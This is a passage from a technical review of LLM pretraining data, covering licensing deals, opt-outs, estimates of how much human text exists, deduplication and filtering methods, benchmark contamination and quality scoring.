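Most prices come from press reports, and the deals often cover the display of content in a chatbot as well as training. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, and in July 2025 that Amazon's agreement with *The New York Times* was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked authors to agree to three-year licences at $5,000 a book, which author and publisher would split.

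At $5,000 for a book of 80,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, the price is 5 cents a token. At that rate, the 13.7 trillion tokens in Reflection's Beam corpus would cost about $685 billion. If a developer had $1 billion to spend on the same corpus, each book's worth of text would earn about $7. Web pages are worth less per token than books, but the gap between $685 billion and $1 billion is so wide that licensing can cover only selected parts of a corpus, unless most owners accept tiny sums collected automatically. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, calls it infeasible to get permission from every owner at web scale.

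Licences also affect which crawlers publishers allow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde*, *Bild* and several other papers admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse its competitors'. These publishers use blocking partly to bargain.

### What permission costs in capability

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse a model is when it is trained only on permitted text. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every document whose site disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which was 8% of the tokens, and trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with those documents and one without. The model trained without them averaged 42.8 on ten general tests, and the other averaged 42.5. That small lead came entirely from one test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Across the other nine, the model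 trained with all the data was ahead by 0.3 points, which suggests there was no measurable difference. Removing a further 1,158 news sites changed almost nothing.

This is partly because other sites republish text. After the filtering, 0.267% of documents still shared a long passage with *The New York Times*, down from 0.354%, often because another site had republished it. An opt-out therefore gives the owner less protection, and takes less from the developer, than it appears to.

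Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. Including text from medical sites that had opted out raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of public-health and science claims. The gain on biomedical questions did not appear in a much shorter run. The effect is modest but plausible, because a few publishers control much of the specialist text and fewer sites repeat it.

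A stricter approach uses only text that is out of copyright or whose owners have actively allowed reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training budget. The Comma models were stronger on academic knowledge and code and weaker on everyday common sense, which is consistent with a corpus that contains many papers and official documents but few blogs and hobby sites.

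This shows that unlicensed text was not necessary to reach the level of a small model from 2023, but it leaves open whether current models need it. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon trained on about 22 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the larger Comma run, and nobody has assembled that much openly licensed text. Respecting opt-outs is much easier to scale. Apertus, a Swiss model family from September 2025, trained on 15 trillion tokens after its developers removed text from sites that had opted out, including text in older crawls.

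Openly licensed data is also less likely to be taken down after a legal complaint, which matters more to researchers than to companies. *The Common Pile* notes that such complaints have forced the removal of public datasets such as the Pile. A company can keep a disputed corpus private, but an open project has to publish its data so that others can check its work.

### China's dataset plan

China's government is trying to increase the supply of data directly. On 8 June 2026 its National Data Administration published a draft plan to expand the supply, circulation and sale of industry datasets. Jiang (2026) reports in *The world faces an AI data crunch* that the agency wants validated collections by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, farming, energy, finance, healthcare, education, robotics and self-driving cars. The data would include text, code, images, audio and video.

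Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, describes this as treating data as strategic infrastructure, like a power grid. Chinese developers particularly need this approach because Chinese makes up only a small share of the web, and Chinese publishers, too, have begun to forbid training on their work. A state can pay for shared datasets that no single company would fund and set common standards for checking them. But much everyday Chinese writing and speech is in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers, and collections of factory and hospital records would not replace it.

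## How much human text exists and when it would be used up

Opt-outs and licences affect how much text a developer may use, but the amount people have written is also limited. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference, puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes text too poor to train on and counts the rest several times, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The paper projected that, if trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely around 2028.

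No later estimate seems to have replaced this one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as evidence that compute is growing faster than the supply of text.

### From web pages to an effective stock

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024) gives the full calculation. It uses Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and infers the index's size from 100 test words. If a word occurs in 1% of pages in a clean sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The paper's median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The measurement is shaky because Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same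 words.

An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens at 4 bytes per token, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which draws each number from a range, gave a median of 510 trillion, probably because the ranges extend further above these values than below them.

They then adjusted for quality and repetition. They judged that a developer could use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse, based partly on an experiment in which the best model came from keeping a tenth of a Common Crawl sample. They multiplied the result by 3 to 5 to account for training on the same text more than once. In the research they relied on, repetition could give a gain of up to 15 times, but only with a wasteful number of passes through the text.

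| Step | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1,200 billion |
| Raw text | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share worth using | 20% | 10–40% |
| Gain from repetition | 4 times | 3 to 5 times |

The last two middle values are the approximate geometric midpoints of Epoch's ranges. Multiplying the middle values together gives about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the figure in the paper. The figure in the summary is "on the order of" 300 trillion. Without the allowance for repetition, the estimate is about 75 trillion to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

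The estimated share of text worth using may be too high. At Epoch's average document length, the 97 billion distinct documents that Reflection gathered for Beam would hold about 170 trillion tokens, yet the final corpus had 13.7 trillion, or 8%, even with code repositories and PDFs added. Near-duplicates account for some of the difference, and a developer with more compute might have filtered less strictly. But if the true share is close to 10% rather than 20%, the effective stock is about half as large.

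### How quickly training runs approach it

Epoch projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. The simpler projection extends the past growth of training sets, a factor of about 2.4 a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

The other projection estimates dataset size from training compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, D = √(20C/6). For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Epoch expected in 2028, this gives about 400 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters.

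The compute-optimal corpus grows with the square root of compute, so a fourfold yearly increase in compute doubles it each year. The web grows far more slowly. The text on an average page and the number of internet users have each been growing by 2–4% a year, while the estimated size of Google's index has barely changed in a decade. Epoch estimated that the total amount of text on the web grows by 0–10% a year. At 3%, the supply would grow by 16% in five years, while demand would grow 32-fold.

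Some new text isn't written by humans. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, cite a finding by the search-marketing company Ahrefs that 74.2% of newly published pages contain AI-generated material. A page counts even if a person wrote most of it, so this doesn't mean AI writes three-quarters of new text. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

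When demand doubles yearly, large errors in the estimated stock of text have a modest effect on the date it would be used up. Halving the stock brings that date forward by one year, and a tenfold increase from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens delays it by only 3.3 years. The growth rate of compute affects the date more. If compute only doubled each year, the compute-optimal corpus would take two years to double, and the same tenfold increase in stock would delay the date by almost seven years.

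Progress could continue for a while after developers had used all the available text, because they could train ever larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Epoch calculated that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but that it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute and the gains would then level off. Epoch thought improvement might continue for another three to six years, at a slowing rate.

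### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), is often quoted with different dates. In its opening summary, high-quality text runs out "before 2026", while Epoch's 2024 summary of the same forecast gives the date as 2024. The original table explains the difference, as its two projections had medians in early and mid-2024 and 90% intervals that ended in 2025. Even so, Epoch's staff saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

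The earlier forecast assumed about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and papers. Training data exceeded that amount on schedule, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. But by then RefinedWeb's success with filtered web pages had raised Epoch's estimate of high-quality text about fivefold, and evidence that models can reuse text had raised it by another factor of 2 to 5, to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens. Demand grows 2.4 times a year, so it takes nearly four years to grow 25-fold, which accounts for most of the forecast's move to 2028.

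Both changes concerned which text is usable and how many times it can be used, and neither depended on finding more text. Another change of this kind could easily move the date again.

### How overtraining brings the date forward

These dates assume 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining by 5 times means using 100 tokens per parameter, which requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. If demand doubles every year, it grows by that factor in just over a year, so Epoch's date moves from 2028 to 2027, when the largest run would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Overtraining by 100 times requires ten times as much text, which moves the date to 2025. By the same formula, a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use the whole stock at that level of overtraining.

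Epoch chose these cases using a model in which a developer divides a compute budget between training and serving customers. The more demand depends on price and quality, the more profitable overtraining becomes. The extreme case was unlikely for the largest models because they cost the most to overtrain. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was overtrained by a factor of nearly 100, but the 70-billion version by only about 10.

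Many recent models are also harder to place on this scale because they use only some of their parameters on each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the compute-optimal ratio, but 673 per active parameter, or 34 times overtrained. Epoch's formula was derived for models that use all their parameters on every token, so it does not show which count to use.

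### Corpora disclosed in 2025 and 2026

If training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI's table covers training sets up to August 2025. Later figures come from developers' own reports, including *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Year | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 trillion |
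| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| Beam | 2026 | 13.7 trillion (unique) |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

The largest of these corpora was ahead of the trend in 2025 and well behind it in 2026. Epoch's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is more than four times any other entry, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, has 23 trillion. The 150 trillion figure may have been inferred from estimated compute, so it deserves little weight. Token counts are only roughly comparable because tokenizers split text differently. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and its developers estimate that other tokenizers would split the same text into more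 than 15 trillion tokens.

The levelling-off may reflect what these developers can collect. Only Google can use its index, and Epoch estimated that Common Crawl holds only about 130 trillion raw tokens. If a fifth of them are worth using, that leaves 26 trillion, so a corpus of 30 trillion to 36 trillion that also includes code and PDFs may contain most of what is freely available. A simpler explanation for the smaller corpora is that their developers had less compute. The A.X K2 team planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens but trained on only 6.4 trillion of them, so it evidently did not run out of text.

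OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the corpus sizes of their leading models, but these can be roughly estimated from training compute. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training GPT-6 Astra. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 58 trillion tokens, which matches the 2.4-times trend, and one overtrained 5 times would use about 130 trillion. Both estimates are probably too high, since some of the compute must have gone to post-training. Reaching Epoch's 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take fifty times as much compute, or nearly three years of growth at fourfold a year. This suggests that a compute-optimal run would reach that level in 2029 rather than 2028, if no other laboratory is far ahead.

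### Text outside the searchable web

Search engines can't index most of what people type. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by calculating a platform's total from how often its users post, then dividing that total by the platform's share of web traffic. This method gives 3,000 trillion tokens for all such platforms when based on Facebook, and 140 trillion when based on Reddit, an open platform they used as a check. They chose a middle value of 760 trillion.

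Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the team estimated at 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. These estimates are probably too low, because the team converted an average message of 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens. Its own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about 7 tokens per message, or nearly 260 trillion a year. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of it is unique.

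Adding text from closed platforms and private messages would roughly triple the raw stock, but Epoch found that this would delay the point when the stock is used up by only about a year and a half. Epoch left private text out because using it would violate people's privacy and probably bring lawsuits, much of it is low quality, and it is held by competing companies. The last reason applies less to owners such as Meta and Google, since each could gain a large supply that smaller developers lack without using the other's messages.

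Printed books are easier to obtain. *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI companies are buying books in bulk, some of them rare, and destroying them after taking their text. Harvard's scanned volumes average about 242,000 tokens each. At that length, 100 million different books would hold about 24 trillion tokens, a quarter to a third of the distinct web text that Epoch counts as usable. Most of the book text would be edited prose.

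### Text the stock includes but a developer may lack

The worldwide stock of text is spread very unevenly across languages. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. On Epoch's figures, a language with 0.1% of the web's text would have 75 billion to 100 billion distinct usable tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model of 4 billion to 5 billion parameters in a single pass, so a developer who wants a larger model in that language is already short of text.

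Opt-outs have less effect on when the global stock of text would be used up. Removing the sites that disallow AI crawlers reduced FineWeb-Edu's token count by 8%. If the whole stock shrank by the same proportion and demand doubled yearly, it would be used up about six weeks sooner.

### Images and video

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens. That figure lies between an estimate that an image carries at least three tokens' worth of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. At 30 tokens each, ten years of the world's photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens. Counting each second of video as 30 tokens too, they estimated the total stock of video at 1,350 trillion tokens.

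People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or almost a trillion seconds a year. Using the paper's own rate of 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would come to about 280 trillion tokens, rather than the 100 trillion it reports. The total depends heavily on that rate. If the useful content of a video is mostly the speech, 3 tokens a second is closer, and a full year of uploads would yield less than 3 trillion tokens. Video may help a model learn about movement and objects, but these totals are too uncertain to show that it could replace text.

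### The case against "running out"

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds networks for sharing private data, disputes that AI has run out of data. In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, it accepts that developers have already taken the easiest material from the public web. But it estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, and that people, companies and governments hold the remaining 180 zettabytes or more.

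The percentage is true but not very informative. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens takes up about 144 terabytes, less than a billionth of 180 zettabytes. Most of the rest is presumably video, sensor readings, backups and copies. Villalobos and colleagues make a similar point about astronomy and genomics, which produce perhaps a thousand times more data than the web's text, much of it noisy or redundant.

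OpenMined has a much stronger case for particular kinds of work. A model for hospitals needs clinical records, genetic data and readings from patients' devices, which are scattered among hospitals, insurers and patients. Developers can let a model look up these private records when a user asks a question, without training on them. This gives the model current facts, but it is unlikely to teach the kind of judgement a doctor acquires from thousands of cases.

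Conversations with chatbots are another growing source. According to OpenMined, ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If the average prompt had 50 tokens (an invented figure), that would be about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any corpus in the table above. Many of the prompts would be repetitive, and OpenAI would need permission to train on some of them. Still, the prompts show what people want help with and where they correct the model's answers, which public web pages rarely do.

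## Removing duplicates, junk and test questions

Epoch's estimate of the text supply assumed that a developer can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text. The share within that range depends on how the developer cleans the corpus. Cleaning usually means deleting copies and pages that break simple rules, and searching for questions from the tests the developer will later use to evaluate the model. Each step also removes some text worth keeping.

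### Exact copies

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short number. Identical documents always get the same number, and different ones practically never do, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the numbers instead of comparing the texts. Li and colleagues used this method to cut CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They then removed pages whose addresses were on lists of spam and adult sites, which left 39.1 billion.

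Hashing finds only exact copies, because changing a single character gives a document a completely different hash. A page that prints today's date therefore looks new each day the crawler fetches it. Builders still hash documents before searching for near copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, explains that the search for near copies would catch exact ones too, but hashing removes them with much less computation.

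### Near copies

To find near copies, a program splits each document into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams. With runs of five words, "the cat sat on the mat today" gives "the cat sat on the", "cat sat on the mat" and "sat on the mat today". The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either. It falls quickly as the wording changes. A 100-word page has 96 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 91 runs out of 101, a similarity of 90%. Three scattered changes reduce it to 73%.

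Comparing every pair among 10 billion documents would take 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. A technique called MinHash avoids this. It applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each distinct n-gram in a pair of documents is equally likely to produce the smallest hash, and the two documents have the same minimum only if that n-gram occurs in both. The chance that their minimums match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, the fraction of their distinct n-grams that occur in both. Repeating this with different hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called its signature.

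Locality-sensitive hashing then cuts the signature into b buckets of r numbers each, and treats two documents as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one bucket. A given bucket agrees with probability s^r, and all b buckets fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used MinHash with 14 buckets of 8 hashes each. Two documents that are 50% alike have a 0.5⁸, or 0.0039, chance of matching in any given bucket, so the chance that they match in at least one and count as duplicates is 1 − 0.9961¹⁴, or about 5%. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, kept these settings, as did Yılmaz and colleagues for their Turkish corpus. RefinedWeb had used 450 buckets of 20.

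| Similarity of the two documents | Matched with 14 buckets of 8 | Matched with 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 56% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99.96% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's deduplication settings separate near copies from merely similar pages more sharply than FineWeb's, but they need 80 times as many hashes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* paper, written by the dataset's builders, calls using fewer hashes a reasonable trade-off.

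False matches can also spread, because the program groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If documents A and B both match C, all three join one cluster even when A and B don't match each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a further check on most candidate pairs that counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. JD.com's *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) instead sets a stricter threshold of 90% similarity.

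### Why FineWeb kept some of its copies

Penedo and colleagues began with 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, after some basic filtering. They first deduplicated across all the snapshots, deleting any page that matched one in a newer snapshot. This left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of them, scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of these scored about as well as the RefinedWeb model.

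The team looked for the reason in a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplicating across snapshots had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and kept 31 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, then trained one model on it and another on the text they had kept. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept pages had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting.

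This probably happened because good pages stay online longer than spam. A useful article from 2013 was often still online years later, so the program found it in a newer snapshot and deleted the 2013 copy. A spam page that vanished within a month had no later copy, so the program kept it. After deduplication across all snapshots, the article and the spam page each count once. With deduplication only within snapshots, the article counts once for every snapshot that contains it. Hugging Face suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 copies does harm.

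Some builders get a similar result as a side effect of splitting up the work. Olmo 3's developers divided 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards and searched each one separately for near copies. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that this method never compares copies in different shards. If documents go to shards at random, two copies of a page will both survive 31 times out of 32, while 100,000 copies will be cut to about 32.

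FineWeb's experiment does not show how many copies are too many. The training sample was less than 2% of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page with 100 copies would appear in it about twice, whereas training on the whole corpus would include all 100. *K2-V2* (2025) describes deduplicating across all snapshots and then choosing which documents to repeat, which gives more control. The number of copies can help with that choice; *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), for example, treats a page's presence in several independently filtered corpora as a sign of quality.

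Deduplicating only within each snapshot also makes a corpus look larger than it is. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles that inherits FineWeb's duplicates, has 79 million English articles from 21 million addresses. When deduplicated across snapshots, FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens shrank to about 4 trillion, fewer than the 5.5 trillion tokens of English web text in Beam.

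### Different words, same content

MinHash misses pages that repeat the same content in different words or with different numbers. Li and colleagues found clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for each US state. They detected these pages by converting each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for embeddings that were close together. MinHash had already reduced the collection from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and this step reduced it to 6.42 billion.

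Removing duplicates by similarity score also produces many errors. GPT-4o classified 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more as not duplicates. Technical documents are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they share so much vocabulary. The team therefore required several close matches before deleting a document, which lowered the error rate to 28%. Despite the remaining errors, models trained without this deduplication did worse.

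Whether two texts count as duplicates may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web texts and compared how each original and its translation would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so a second version taught the model less that was new.

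They express this as an effective number of documents, n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K), where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the training signal that comes from meaning rather than wording. For 10 billion documents with 1 billion distinct meanings, the effective number is about 5 billion if ρ is 0.1 and about 1.7 billion if ρ is 0.5. These example values are invented, and the team's training runs used exact repeats and models of at most 344 million parameters. The size of the effect in a large model is therefore unknown, but it would mean that a fixed stock of text provides less independent training data as models improve.

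### Filtering by rules

Simple rules can identify many bad pages without analysing their meaning. Rules written for two early corpora, C4 and the MassiveText collection used to train Gopher, are still widely used. They delete pages that are very short, repeat the same lines, contain too many symbols or lack common words such as "the" and "of". C4's rules also delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and every page that contains a curly bracket.

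The rule against curly brackets was meant to remove leftover web code, but it also deletes almost any page with a program in C, Java or JavaScript. Other rules delete tables of rainfall figures for having too few letters and pages of equations for having too many symbols. Li and colleagues checked samples of what each rule removed, then loosened or dropped the worst rules.

| The rule deletes pages with | Usual limit | CuraWeb's limit |
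|---|---|---|
| Few words | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Many symbols per word | More than 0.1 | More than 0.38 |
| A low ratio of alphabetic characters | Below 0.8 | Below 0.26 |
| Mostly bullet points | 90% of lines or more | No limit |
| Few of the required common words | 2 or fewer | No limit |

Pages on mathematics, science and code were exempt from the rules. The usual limits would have kept 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion documents, while the new limits kept 34.2 billion. A model that scored the writing then rejected 11 billion of the documents that had passed, so much of the additional text was still poor.

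Penedo and colleagues found that, of C4's rules, the punctuation rule most improved scores on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but it deleted about 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a milder rule that deletes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. To set this limit, they compared the two versions of the 2013 snapshot and looked for features more common in the worse one. Together with limits on repeated and very short lines, the new rule removed about 22% of tokens and raised average scores by about 1%.

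Deleting unwanted lines, such as a cookie notice in a good article, saves more text than deleting whole pages. Gowtham and colleagues compared the two approaches on small models. Filtering only by web address and language left 42.4 billion tokens and gave a score of 41.8. Rules that deleted whole pages cut this to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.2. Applying some of those rules to single lines instead kept 27.2 billion tokens and raised the score to 45.5.

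### Sorting pages by subject first

For Beam, Reflection first removed exact copies, then used small classifiers to sort pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology, and general English. It handled other languages separately. It then removed near copies within each group and gave each group its own rules.

To choose the rules, the team had a language model score thousands of pages per group from 0 to 4. For each possible rule, the team calculated how much it would raise the average score of the remaining text, divided by the share of tokens it would delete. A rule that deletes 10% of the tokens and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.1 has a ratio of 1, and deleting pages at random has a ratio of 0. The team read samples of what the leading candidates would remove, adopted one, and repeated the search until no remaining rule improved the text enough to justify the tokens it would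 delete.

| Web pages about | Tokens after sorting | After removing near copies | After rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 trillion | 0.55 trillion | 0.30 trillion |
| Code | 2.42 trillion | 1.17 trillion | 0.96 trillion |
| Other science and technology | 6.91 trillion | 3.99 trillion | 3.38 trillion |
| General English | 100.8 trillion | 47.0 trillion | 14.9 trillion |

The rules removed 68% of the general English but only 15% of the science and technology. Reflection applied the standard MassiveText-style rules to the technical web text in its finished corpus and found that they would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each group, or about 1.8 trillion tokens and 13% of the whole corpus. This shows how much the results of two filters differ, and does not by itself prove that the extra text improves a model. But a developer who relied on the standard rules could easily conclude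 that the web had little technical writing left.

After classifiers removed more low-quality pages, 9.7 trillion tokens of web text remained, or 18% of the amount left after removing near copies. This is towards the lower end of Epoch's estimated range of 10–40%. The 8% share calculated earlier for Beam was lower mainly because it started from text that still contained near copies.

### Test questions in the corpus

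Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that are often available online with their answers. If the training data contains those questions, a model can score well by memorizing them, and the score then overstates its ability. This problem is called contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several forms, including exact copies, paraphrases, the documents the questions came from, and later discussions of the benchmark.

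The usual way to find test questions in a training corpus is to index their n-grams and search the corpus for them. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Reflection uses runs of 13 tokens and deletes any document that contains at least 30% of the runs in a test item. A 60-token question has 48 such runs, so a document that copies 27 tokens in a row contains 15 of them and is deleted. Reflection divides by the length of the test item rather than the document so that it can still detect a question in a long page. *K2-Horizon* uses runs of 8 tokens, extends each match token by token, and scores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, so copying only the question counts for less.

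These checks can also delete text that didn't come from a test, since a test question may contain a common phrase or a famous quotation. JD.com found that its check removed too much, so it added a list of permitted n-grams.

Filters that look for matching runs of 13 tokens easily miss paraphrases. Changing one token in every 13 is enough to prevent a match, even though a reader would recognise the question at once. These filters also miss translations, as both *K2-Horizon* and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus of text translated into 36 languages, acknowledge.

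In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for disguised copies of test questions. They used embeddings to find the closest matches to each question, then had a language model judge whether each match taught everything needed to solve it. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best standard check removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches and 0.3% of the MBPP matches.

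These percentages could be too high or too low. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will include one. A model that learned to flatten lists from ordinary programs has a real skill, and it seems harsh to call that contamination. The team also checked up to 500 candidates per problem, so even a low error rate could produce some false matches, although a stronger model rechecked the flagged ones. But the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and would surely have found more matches in the rest.

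Their training experiments are more informative about inflated scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Trained on | Gain on the half used | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | Exact copies or rewritten versions | About 20 points | About 20 points |
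| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Rewritten versions | 2 points | 7 points |

The model improved on questions it had never seen, but mostly not on related benchmarks. It had apparently learned to handle that type of question rather than to reason better in general. The comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test both before and after.

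The team then mixed rewritten MuSR questions into other training data at 4 per 10,000 examples, their estimate of the natural rate of disguised copies. Scores on the unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. A little contamination can therefore raise scores substantially, but the experiment doesn't show that published MuSR scores are too high by that much, since the team found no copies of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. By contrast, at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, and the developers have since removed them.

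Outsiders cannot search an unpublished corpus, so they have to test the model. *Excess Separability* describes a method that compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to score highest, so the chance that it beats 999 random orders is 1 in 1,000. The method misses paraphrases and questions that entered the corpus one at a time.

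Contamination could also mislead research on filtering, because a filter that happens to favour pages with test questions will appear to select better text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested one filter for this problem. The study removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks (0.13% of the 630 million documents in a DCLM corpus) and trained new models on the rest. The filter still beat random selection, so exact copies did not explain its advantage, though paraphrased questions might have contributed.

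## Scoring documents for quality

Most pages that get past deduplication and simple rules are readable, but many are press releases, product descriptions or superficial answers to common questions. Developers therefore train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and then drop the low-scoring documents or use them less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this step cut Beam's general English web text from 14.9 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion.

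### Building a quality classifier

Grading every page with a large language model would take far too much compute. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, nearly twenty times the compute used to train DCLM's best 7-billion-parameter model. Developers usually have the large model grade a sample, then train a smaller model to imitate its grades. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a method that saves more compute by grouping similar documents and having the large model grade only those whose quality is hard to estimate from their group.

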